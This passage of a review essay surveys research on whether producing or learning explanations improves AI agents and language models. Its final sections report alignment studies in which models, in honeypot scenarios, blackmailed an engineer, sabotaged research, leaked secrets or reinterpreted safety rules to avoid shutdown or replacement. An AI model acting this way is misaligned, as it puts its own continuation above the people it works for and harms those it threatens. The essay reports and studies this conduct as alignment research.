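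Whether an extra prediction task helps depends on which information the agent has to predict, rather than how much. All the 2D agents in the main experiments had to reconstruct the image they were seeing, pixel by pixel, at every step. An image contains much more information than a short sentence, but reconstructing it wasn't enough for the agents without explanations. Agents with explanations did just as well when they no longer had to reconstruct images.

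To test whether learning to write sentences helps regardless of their content, Lampinen and colleagues had some agents predict sentences drawn at random from all the possible explanations. This didn't help. Other agents had to predict sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing. In the basic task, these agents learned much more slowly than agents with normal explanations, and they never learned the wand task. This suggests that explanations need to be about the agent's own behaviour. However, the unrelated sentences were also harder to predict, because the agent couldn't know which object the next one would be about, and some of the harm may have come from that noise.

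Perhaps the agents simply needed practice at recognising colours and shapes. In another control, they spent half of their episodes on a simpler task, in which they saw a word such as "red" and had to choose the matching object. This made them no better at finding the odd one out, even when each task had its own policy head. (There were only two runs per condition here too.)

The explanation loss fell well before the agents mastered the task, which suggests that they began learning to explain their choices before they had learned to make them. The loss fell fastest for property explanations but also fell early for reward explanations. This fits the idea that learning to explain prepares the agent for learning to choose. It isn't strong evidence by itself, because the explanations share many fixed words, such as "Correct because it is", and an agent can lower its loss considerably just by learning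 those.

### A perfect teacher and agents that couldn't read

The main experiments used only three to five runs per condition. That is enough to establish a gap as large as 93% versus 30%, since runs of the same kind differed by about a percentage point, but smaller differences are less certain.

A bigger limitation is that the explanations came from a program with access to every fact about the simulated room. They were always correct, used a small set of words, and arrived at exactly the right moment. A person would be slower and sometimes wrong. The agent had up to 16 steps at the end of a 2D episode to practise the reward explanation, but a single step worked almost as well in a follow-up test, so people might not need to repeat themselves much within an episode. The agents still needed similar explanations over a great many episodes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in domains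 people don't understand well, nobody may know the right explanation, and forcing a network to follow a simple one could do harm.

The agents also started with no knowledge of language, so "triangle" was at first an arbitrary label whose meaning they had to learn along with the task. A person can often understand a new explanation the first time because they already know the words. This experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a learner can gain from knowing a language. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions without words could probably have the same effect.

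A later study raises a related doubt about whether the sentences need to explain anything. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 puzzles in a small grid world, with ten runs for each setting. An agent could see only part of the grid, didn't know the goal, and earned a reward only for reaching it. At every step, it also had to predict a short text giving its position, the goal, the next subgoal, whether its last action had brought it closer, and what it was carrying.

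The puzzles came in four levels of difficulty, with 15 at each level. Predicting the text helped only at the two middle levels. Agents that predicted it did better than those that didn't on all 15 puzzles at the second level and on 40% of those at the third. Both kinds of agent succeeded at the easiest level and failed at the hardest.

Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text for two second-level puzzles. Predicting only the goal and subgoal, the parts that come closest to explaining what the agent should be doing, barely helped. Predicting only the agent's position and the effect of its last action worked about as well as predicting everything. This is some evidence against the view that explanations help because they reveal the structure of the task, though two puzzles are too few to settle the matter. On these puzzles, the agent seems to have benefited more from keeping track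 of its position, which it needed but couldn't always see.

### Agents built on language models

A language model has already learned what the words mean, so it can do more with an explanation than the agents in *Tell me why!* could. In their 2023 paper, Lampinen and colleagues turned the wand task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features were ever relevant, and Chinchilla then had to handle an episode in which the third was relevant. It succeeded only when the worked episodes included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. But it also wrote its own explanations and reasoning during the test episode, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

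*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with an objective very similar to the one in *Tell me why!*. The learner, with 8 billion weights, answered a question and then received a written critique from a model with 235 billion. One version of the training used the critique only in the prompt for a second attempt. Another also trained the learner to predict the critique, as an auxiliary loss. All the tests measured accuracy on the first attempt, before any critique.

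| Test | No critique | Critique in the prompt | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

On three of these four tests, with Binary Matrix the clear exception, putting the critiques in the prompt during training barely changed first attempts, while learning to predict them helped. The comparison avoids one weakness of the original experiment, because this learner could read and had a chance to use each critique in its second attempt. But the critic was a far larger model, and the learner may have picked up some of the critic's knowledge by learning to imitate it. If so, the gain came partly from having a better teacher, as it did for the agents in the simulated rooms.

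Results with robots are less encouraging. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) studied models that take a camera image and a command and output movements. Such a model can also write a plan, the next subtask and the locations of objects before it moves. This improves performance but slows the model down, so the researchers trained several versions to find where the benefit came from. The figures below are changes in success rate on simulated tasks, compared with a model trained without reasoning text.

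| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Write the reasoning in some examples and output actions in others | +1.9 |
| Learn to write the reasoning first, then learn to act | +5.4 |
| Read the reasoning before acting, without learning to write it | +2.9 |
| Process empty tokens instead of reasoning | −3.8 |

The first row shows the plain auxiliary loss, which has a small effect. Chen and colleagues suspect that when the model learns to predict actions and reasoning together, it uses largely separate weights for each, so the reasoning does little to improve the actions. The models also learned by copying demonstrations of the correct movements, so the text had less to add than it would for an agent that learns only from a reward.

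The most successful shortcut was to train the model to write the reasoning and then the action, but leave out the reasoning in some training examples so that it could also act without it. On the main simulated benchmark, this model succeeded 89.4% of the time without writing out any reasoning at test time, close to the 90.8% of a model that always did. It differed from the model that only read the reasoning only in that it also had to learn to write it. This supports the claim that producing explanations helps more than receiving them, although here the best results came from doing both. On real robots, which faced more varied tasks, writing out the reasoning at test time still gave the best results.

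Some agents now write their own explanations, since a program or a stronger model won't always be available to write them. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a language-model agent tries alternatives to an expert's action, sees what happens, and writes why the expert's action may be better. It then learns to produce this explanation followed by the expert's action, so it is still copying correct actions as well.

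Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained an agent to predict only the words of its own accounts of its decisions, not its actions. The agent, built on the small language model Qwen3.5-4B, attempted to fix real software problems. After each attempt, successful or not, it described an important decision it had made, the evidence for or against that decision, and what it should do differently. The agent never saw its old accounts again, so they could help later attempts only by changing its weights.

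The agent got better at acting by learning only to explain what it did. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 48.0% and took several times as long. The two methods differ by six problems, which is too few to show that explaining is better than learning from rewards.

Light and colleagues also trained the agent on single problems that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After training, it solved one of them 1.75% of the time and another 3.29% of the time. The researchers present this as learning without any initial success. However, an agent with a 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent may have been able to solve the first problem occasionally before training.

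The content of the explanations affected how the agent behaved. When the instructions also required an explanation of how a successful attempt could have been more direct, the agent took 13% fewer turns in later attempts, although training did not penalise long ones. Training also increased the probability of correct steps more often than that of mistakes. Of the steps that a stronger model had judged correct, 32% became more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the figures were 44% and 45%.

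The agent did equally well when it wrote its accounts without knowing whether its solution had passed the final tests. Light and colleagues think it learned enough from the tests it ran while working. Like most of the students in the self-explanation studies, the agent had nobody to check its explanations. Light and colleagues warn that this kind of training can also reinforce mistaken ones.

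## Language models trained or prompted with explanations of answers

The software agent at the end of the previous section got better at fixing bugs by learning to describe its own decisions. Earlier attempts to get the same benefit in text classification and question answering had more mixed results. Language models learned early on to write convincing explanations, but their answers often didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

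### Good explanations, same answers

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned the 11-billion-weight version of Google's language model T5 to explain its answers. If the input began with the word "explain", the model had to write a label and then a reason. For a review complaining about a film's acting, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target was just the label.

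One of the tasks was *natural language inference*, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Human raters accepted 90% of the model's explanations on this task, but only 78% of those that people had written for the dataset. The model could also explain its answers on a second inference dataset, for which it had seen labels but no explanations, and raters accepted 82% of those explanations.

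The model's accuracy on the first dataset was 92.3%, above the previous record of 91.6%, but the explanations probably didn't cause the improvement. When Narang and colleagues kept every label but cut the number of training explanations, eventually to 100, accuracy hardly changed. On a reading test, T5 scored 86.6 when trained with explanations and 87.6 when trained without them.

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether explanations help with harder cases. Models trained on ordinary inference data tend to assume that a sentence implies any shorter sentence made from its words. The HANS dataset tests this assumption with sentence pairs built from 118 templates. For example, "If the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" does not imply that the psychologists ran. Zhou and Tan wrote an explanation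 template for each sentence template. They then trained one network to write explanations and another to decide, from a sentence pair and its explanation, whether the first sentence implies the second. Both networks started from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and were trained on between one and sixteen examples of each training template.

The explanations scored well on BLEU, the usual measure, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. With sixteen examples per template, they scored above 90 on familiar templates and above 60 on new ones, as long as the vocabulary was familiar. Yet the classifier did worse with the explanations than one trained on labels alone, for both familiar and new templates and both familiar and new words.

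When the sentences contained new words, 99% of the generated explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in either sentence. The explanations also often left out the phrase "we do not know", which appeared in the reference explanations only when the first sentence did not imply the second. An explanation could therefore match most of its reference and still lack the phrase that determines the label. The classifier's accuracy rose sharply when it received the correct explanations instead, but this shows little about reasoning because that phrase gives the label away.

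### Why explaining need not help

The training loss shows how a model can learn to explain well without learning to answer better. Let x be the input, y the answer and r the explanation. If the answer comes first, the loss for one example is

−log p(y, r | x) = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The first term on the right depends on how well the network chooses an answer. The second depends on how well it explains an answer it can already see, which in training is always correct. The network can therefore lower the second term by learning to justify whatever answer precedes the explanation, a skill that doesn't help it choose one. As with the reinforcement-learning agents, explaining can improve the choice only through the weights that both tasks share. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that their model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

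If the explanation comes first, the loss is

−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The explanation can now change the answer, so a mistake in the explanation can make the answer wrong. Such mistakes hurt Zhou and Tan's classifier, which also could not benefit from learning to write explanations because a separate network wrote them.

### Tasks left out of training

The most encouraging results for training on rationales come from tests on new tasks. Shi and colleagues, whose comparison of training methods appeared in the first section, collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task, from reading comprehension to detecting an author's stance. Tencent's language model Hunyuan-turbo wrote about 250,000 rationales for them. The researchers fine-tuned chat models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family on every task but one and tested them on the remaining one. During testing, the models answered without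 first writing a rationale, so they used no extra computation.

The table gives scores averaged over the four tasks that each served as the unseen task. The researchers trained with rationales using the method that had done best in their earlier comparison, with separately averaged losses.

| Weights | Before fine-tuning | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
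| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

Rationales helped on every task at every model size, but the average gain shrank from about eight points for the smallest model to about one for the largest. The smallest model gained 14 points on questions about the Chinese language and less than one on reading questions that need common sense. The researchers trained each model only once in this experiment, so the largest model's gains of less than a point could be noise.

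Shi and colleagues stress that the 7-billion-weight model trained with rationales beat an untuned model with 72 billion weights on two of the four tasks. On one of these, though, the smaller model also beat it when trained on labels alone, and on the other the margin was only 0.2 points. The unseen tasks may not have been entirely new either, since the collection includes two kinds of reading comprehension and the models could be trained on one and tested on the other.

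On tasks that the models had trained on, rationales helped much less. Even the best method added only 0.3 points for the model with 7 billion weights and 0.4 for the one with 32 billion. Writing the rationale after the label, as in *WT5?!*, hurt the larger models as well as the smallest. Writing it before the answer at test time lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 65.5% for the smallest model and from 91.8% to 88.1% for the largest. When the researchers examined such errors in the 7-billion model, most were misreadings of the text rather than faulty logic. A model that comments on a whole passage has more chances to misread something than one that only needs to find the relevant sentence.

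Marking the important words in a text, instead of explaining the answer in sentences, also gives mixed results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) that it can help a classifier with texts from a new domain, but not consistently across tasks and types of model.

A model's ability to explain may carry over to new tasks even if its answers don't improve. The raters in *WT5?!* judged only whether an explanation supported the answer. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested whether an explanation was *faithful*, meaning that it reflected what had determined the model's answer. They asked a model which word had mattered most, blanked out that word, and checked whether the answer changed. To create training data, they blanked out each word in turn and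 chose the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer.

Before training, a model with 13 billion weights passed this test on 14.0% of tweets it had classified as positive or negative. Training on explanations for tweets raised this to 25.5%. It also raised the pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on natural language inference and by 4.4 on news topics, though the training included neither task. Training on one task reliably helped on another only when the model had to name a word, not when it had to rewrite the sentence with the word removed or changed.

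Better explanations did not reliably come with more accurate answers here either. After the 13-billion-parameter model was trained to name the important word, its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on tweets, but fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on inference and from 81.5% to 59.7% on news topics. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 16 and 22 points.

Model size may matter for this kind of carry-over too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models learned to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. Afterwards, they were tested on a different task, telling whether a hint had influenced their answer. Accuracy rose from 59% to 68% for a model with 397 billion weights but didn't improve for one with 8 billion.

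### Wrong explanations in the prompt

Explanations can also go into the prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model) six demonstrations each, chosen from questions that the model had previously got wrong. Some prompts contained only questions and answers, and others added an explanation of each answer. The explanations came from people (for two of the six datasets), from the model itself, or from another language model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The language models had the correct answer when they wrote their explanations.

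Explanations helped a lot on two tasks. o3-mini's explanations raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4% at spotting which of two sentences was sarcastic, and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". But on commonsense questions and natural language inference, the best explanations added less than a point, and o3-mini's lowered accuracy on inference by almost 12 points. Explanations the models wrote themselves were the least dependable, raising accuracy on the logic task to 87.7% but slightly lowering it on sarcasm.

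The two large gains may owe a lot to the models' own reasoning, because the prompts with explanations also told the model to write an explanation before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no demonstrations, raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.2% on sarcasm and from 51.6% to 80.6% on logic. The same request did not help with commonsense questions or inference, where explained demonstrations hardly helped either.

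Dhaini and colleagues then gave each demonstration in one test an explanation from a different question in the same dataset. The next table combines their accuracies with the changes they report after this swap. For each task, it uses the kind of explanation that worked best when correctly matched.

| Task | No explanations | Matched | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 58.7% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
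| Logical expressions | 67.1% | 92.6% | 74.5% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 76.3% | 74.1% |
| Commonsense questions | 79.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Natural language inference | 72.4% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Judging causes in a story | 61.9% | 63.4% | 56.0% |

(The comparison is rough. The matched explanations are the winners among several kinds, and the researchers selected those demonstrations with a faithfulness score but chose the ones without explanations at random.)

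Dhaini and colleagues describe the models as partially robust because wrong explanations generally lowered accuracy without making it collapse. That isn't very informative by itself, since the models could do most of these tasks reasonably well without any explanations. The more important comparison is between wrong explanations and none, and wrong explanations were better on the first three tasks but not on the last three.

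On sarcasm, accuracy with the swapped explanations was 75.5%, almost the same as when the models were only asked to reason step by step. The format probably produced most of the gain on this task, by getting the model to reason before it answered, and correct content added about six points. Content mattered more on the logic task, where swapping the explanations lowered accuracy by 18 points, to below the level reached with step-by-step reasoning alone. On inference, wrong explanations were clearly worse than none, which suggests that the models were not responding only to the format.

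Swapping within a dataset is also a mild test, because an explanation of one sarcastic sentence may contain useful hints about sarcasm in general. To remove these hints, the researchers took explanations from a different dataset. Accuracy then fell by 7.5 points on average compared with matched explanations. Surprisingly, this was less than the 10.2 points lost from swapping GPT-4o-mini's explanations within a dataset. Perhaps a model can more easily ignore an explanation about another subject than a wrong one about the same subject, but the experiment doesn't test this.

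### Separating content from extra words

Experiments with wrong explanations show that content can matter, but they don't separate the effect of removing correct information from the effect of adding misleading information. Other experiments replace the explanation with text that has the same length or the same words but contains no argument.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write out its reasoning about a question, then put that text into the prompt of a model that had to answer the same question. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was 83.5% when the sentences were shuffled and still 69.6% when all the words were shuffled. Shuffling the words in intact groups of three gave 78.3%. The same pattern appeared across three datasets and eight combinations of models.

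Wikipedia passages of about the same length on the same topic added almost nothing, so length didn't explain the improvement. Deleting sentences that gave the answer made little or no difference, so the model wasn't just copying a stated conclusion either. The content helped mostly through its words and short phrases, and the order of the argument contributed little. However, this setup favours explanations, because the first model had already worked on the question and even a scrambled version of its reasoning can point to the right option. When a model already has the relevant evidence and a proposed answer to check, a correct rationale may add almost nothing. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), removing the rationale changed accuracy by at most one point, while factual errors in it had a larger effect.

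In training, extra words might help because they give the network something else to predict, which could keep it from fitting the labels too closely. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate how natural a conversation sounded, with either a real explanation or random words after each score. Averaged over seven test sets, real explanations reduced the error by about 30% compared with training on scores alone. Random dictionary words achieved roughly a fifth of that reduction, and random words taken from real explanations of the same score achieved about half. Much of the benefit therefore came from vocabulary that went with each score, and a little may have come from having more to predict.

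Explanations can be better without being longer. *BIRD* (2026) describes a way of writing rationales for models that handle images and text. The rationales include checked evidence about what separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Models learned more from them than from a rival method's rationales, which were longer. For one of the models, the *BIRD* rationales averaged 160 tokens and the rival's averaged 185.

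The cleanest comparison of content with length comes from Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a language model with 400 million weights to label users' requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. One version wrote only the verdict, and another added a one-sentence reason after it. Ministral 3 8B, a model about twenty times larger, wrote the reasons for the training data. It was given each request and the label a person had assigned. At test time, the model wrote its verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't affect the verdict.

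The researchers used two kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while *LoRA* keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The first three rows below give the average of a model's accuracy on safe requests and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%. In the last row, lower is better.

| Test | LoRA, verdict only | LoRA, with reason | Full, verdict only | Full, with reason |
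|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests like those in training | 78.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Artificial attempts to trick a chatbot | 55.7% | 69.0% | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Real chat requests from another source | 76.8% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 86.3% |
| Harmless requests wrongly labelled unsafe | 66.0% | 29.1% | 45.7% | 34.2% |

On familiar requests, including the reason improved the LoRA model by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.4). An irrelevant sentence of the same length gave no improvement, so the gain didn't come from the extra words. With full fine-tuning, the gain was only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. The gains were much larger on requests unlike those in training, and they appeared with both kinds of fine-tuning.

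The LoRA gain on familiar requests may partly reflect a poor training setting. In a related network that wrote no reasons, Alderete and colleagues closed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning just by choosing a better learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They did not repeat that search for the model that wrote reasons. That model may also have done better on unfamiliar requests because it learned things about harmful requests from Ministral's sentences that the human labels alone did not convey. Ministral did better than every small model on the artificial attacks and wrongly flagged only 2–3% of the harmless requests.

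## Alignment training that teaches reasons as well as actions

The safety classifier in the previous section only had to judge other people's requests. A language model that works as an agent, reading email and using software on someone's behalf, also has to behave well itself, often in situations its developers didn't foresee. Researchers call the effort to make models behave as intended *alignment*. The usual method is to fine-tune a model on demonstrations of good conduct. As with other examples, the model can learn to copy the actions without learning the principle behind them.

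*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to teach reasons as well as actions to Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic.

### A chance to misbehave

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model instructed to serve American interests learns from the company's emails that someone called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can send emails, so it could threaten to expose him.

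Tests like this are called *honeypots* because they tempt the model with a goal it can reach by misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the figures below are averages over the three.

They think the Claude 4 models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice at using tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the models fell back on what they had learned in *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge amount of text, including many science fiction stories about rogue AIs. One piece of evidence is that misconduct in the sabotage test became much more common when the AI in the scenario had a random name instead of "Claude". The models' good habits seem to have been partly tied to the character they had learned to play.

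### Good conduct, with and without reasons

The researchers first trained on examples of good conduct in scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Another model discarded the responses in which the assistant acted unethically. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

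Next, they generated responses with extra instructions in the *system prompt*, the text in which a developer tells a model its role. In the most effective version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model would learn to respond this way without them, and again kept only the transcripts with good conduct. The assistant now wrote more about its ethical obligations, and misconduct fell to about 3%. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 in each set.

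The third kind of training data, the *difficult advice* transcripts, looked much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, attackers now move faster than the analysts, so a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only when its actions are easy to reverse.

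| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a set of test-like transcripts 28 times its size. None of these transcripts used Claude's hidden "extended thinking". The reasons were in the text the user would see, so this is a case of explanation as output.

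The advice data took six steps to make, all based on Claude's *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have.

1. The researchers split the constitution into smaller sections.
2. For each section, Claude invented a scenario in which a user needs help with a hard problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and rewrote it to sound more like a real person.
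5. Claude answered it, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Another copy of Claude read the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

Skipping step 4 raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, which could be due to chance. Skipping step 6 raised it to 19%, barely below the rate for the model without any of this training.

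### Reasons or better answers?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. In the last ablation, however, the answers from step 5 hardly helped, which complicates this conclusion. Those answers were already advice about ethical dilemmas, written under a prompt that pointed towards the constitution, and such advice normally comes with reasons. If reasons are what matters, they apparently have to be good ones. The rewriting could also have improved the advice as much as the reasons for it.

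The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem. Kutasov and colleagues published an excerpt from each kind of transcript. In the one without extra instructions, an AI that inspects ships' propellers refuses to sabotage a rival system and already gives a brief reason, that doing so would compromise its integrity. In the other, an AI refuses to falsify performance data, and it also plans to document the situation, object to the unfair way its performance is being measured and raise the matter through proper channels. The second excerpt therefore differs from the first in its actions as well as in giving fuller reasons. The extra instructions also introduced ideas about honesty and human authority that the transcripts made without them may not have contained.

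The experiments with Claude show that training on the better responses as a whole works much better than training on correct behaviour alone, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the reasons. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the assistant's actions fixed and change only the explanation, or replace it with an irrelevant passage of the same length, as Alderete and colleagues did for the safety classifier.

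During the tests, the model also writes before it acts, and this writing may help it as chain of thought does. In the published excerpts, a model that chooses blackmail argues in a few sentences that it can't serve American interests once it is gone. A model trained on difficult advice considers five options, including telling management about Kyle's affair and complying with the shutdown. It rejects the unethical ones and complies. Some of the improvement may come from a habit of considering alternatives rather than from what the model has learned about why blackmail is wrong.

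### Documents and stories about the model

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model the constitution before it had learned to chat. Claude wrote a large collection of texts resembling pretraining data, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, that discuss the constitution. It also wrote stories about AIs that behave admirably, narrating the characters' thoughts so that the stories can show why they act as they do. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

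After training on a large set of these documents and stories, and then on general chat transcripts, a model blackmailed in 19% of trials, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. These figures cover only blackmail and come from models at an earlier stage of training, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed the AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries. The researchers don't know whether these themes mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

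Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote each document as a conversation in which a user asks about the model's values and the model answers. Models learned facts about the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations. The researchers suspect that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

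A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled more of it did tend to blackmail less, but some had also simply read more documents, which could have improved both. A team at Google DeepMind that trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar documents found that knowledge came first. Its early models could list the values they were supposed to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. (Whether a model can carry out a procedure after only reading instructions for it in training is a related question that other researchers have tested directly.)

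The effect of the documents also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage, but this was a fairly easy test because the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, also taught values through documents, and their model lost its advantage after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

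### The same cheeses, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a closely related study using openly available models, comes nearer to varying the reasons alone. A *Model Spec* is a document that describes how a model should behave, like Claude's constitution. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict documents that discuss its spec. In Hase and Bansal's scheme, this is close to using an explanation as a prior, because it changes the weights from which fine-tuning starts and so influences what the model learns from the demonstrations.

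In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant states which cheeses it prefers, for example cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

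The two models generalised differently. The first preferred affordable options when asked about art, transport and fashion, topics that never came up in the cheese conversations. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This pattern held on average over four training runs.

Similarly, the explanations given to the reinforcement-learning agents determined whether they followed colour, shape or texture. But those agents received an explanation with each choice, while these models finished training on the reasons before training on any demonstrations began.

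Learning to prefer cream cheese strengthened whichever value the documents had taught the model to connect with that preference. When Li and colleagues replaced the cheese conversations with fine-tuning on general instructions, the models showed the intended value less strongly than those trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations, so the effect did not come from the documents alone.

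According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the behaviour explicitly as a consequence of the value. Mentioning the two together wasn't enough. This is some of the best evidence in either study that explanations do more than expose the model to the right topics, although it comes from an artificial example about shopping and politics.

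Li and colleagues then applied the method to honeypots, in which the model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to leak company secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec for this experiment discusses why fear of termination can distort judgment and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also borrows from Buddhist thought about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted only of short conversations in which the assistant answers in line with the spec.

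| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations worked much better than training on either alone. The middle row matters most because its conversations already included reasoning about the spec. Training first on documents that explained the reasons still improved the results a good deal, especially for the older model.

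With the documents, Li and colleagues also needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar level of misconduct, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. When Qwen3-32B was trained on enough conversations with written reasoning (they tried up to 80,000), it reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. The tests can't show a difference once misconduct is that low, so the documents may only reduce the number of reasoned examples a model needs. Li and colleagues ran each of these comparisons of data size only once.

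### Explained rules and longer rules

If explanations help, a spec that explains its rules should work better than one that only lists them. But a longer list might cover more situations, and general values might be too vague to constrain a model when it matters. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split them into many rules with more detail, until it was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

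Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. In an example given by The Decoder, a model argues that deleting it would be the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

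This makes sense if a model learns from explanations what a rule is for. A rule against irreversible actions doesn't specify whose interests it protects, so a model can use it to justify protecting its own. But the extra rules helped too, so explaining is only one way to remove ambiguity. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

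In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and said it was exploring training that teaches models why its principles matter. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

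### Better behaviour or better test-spotting

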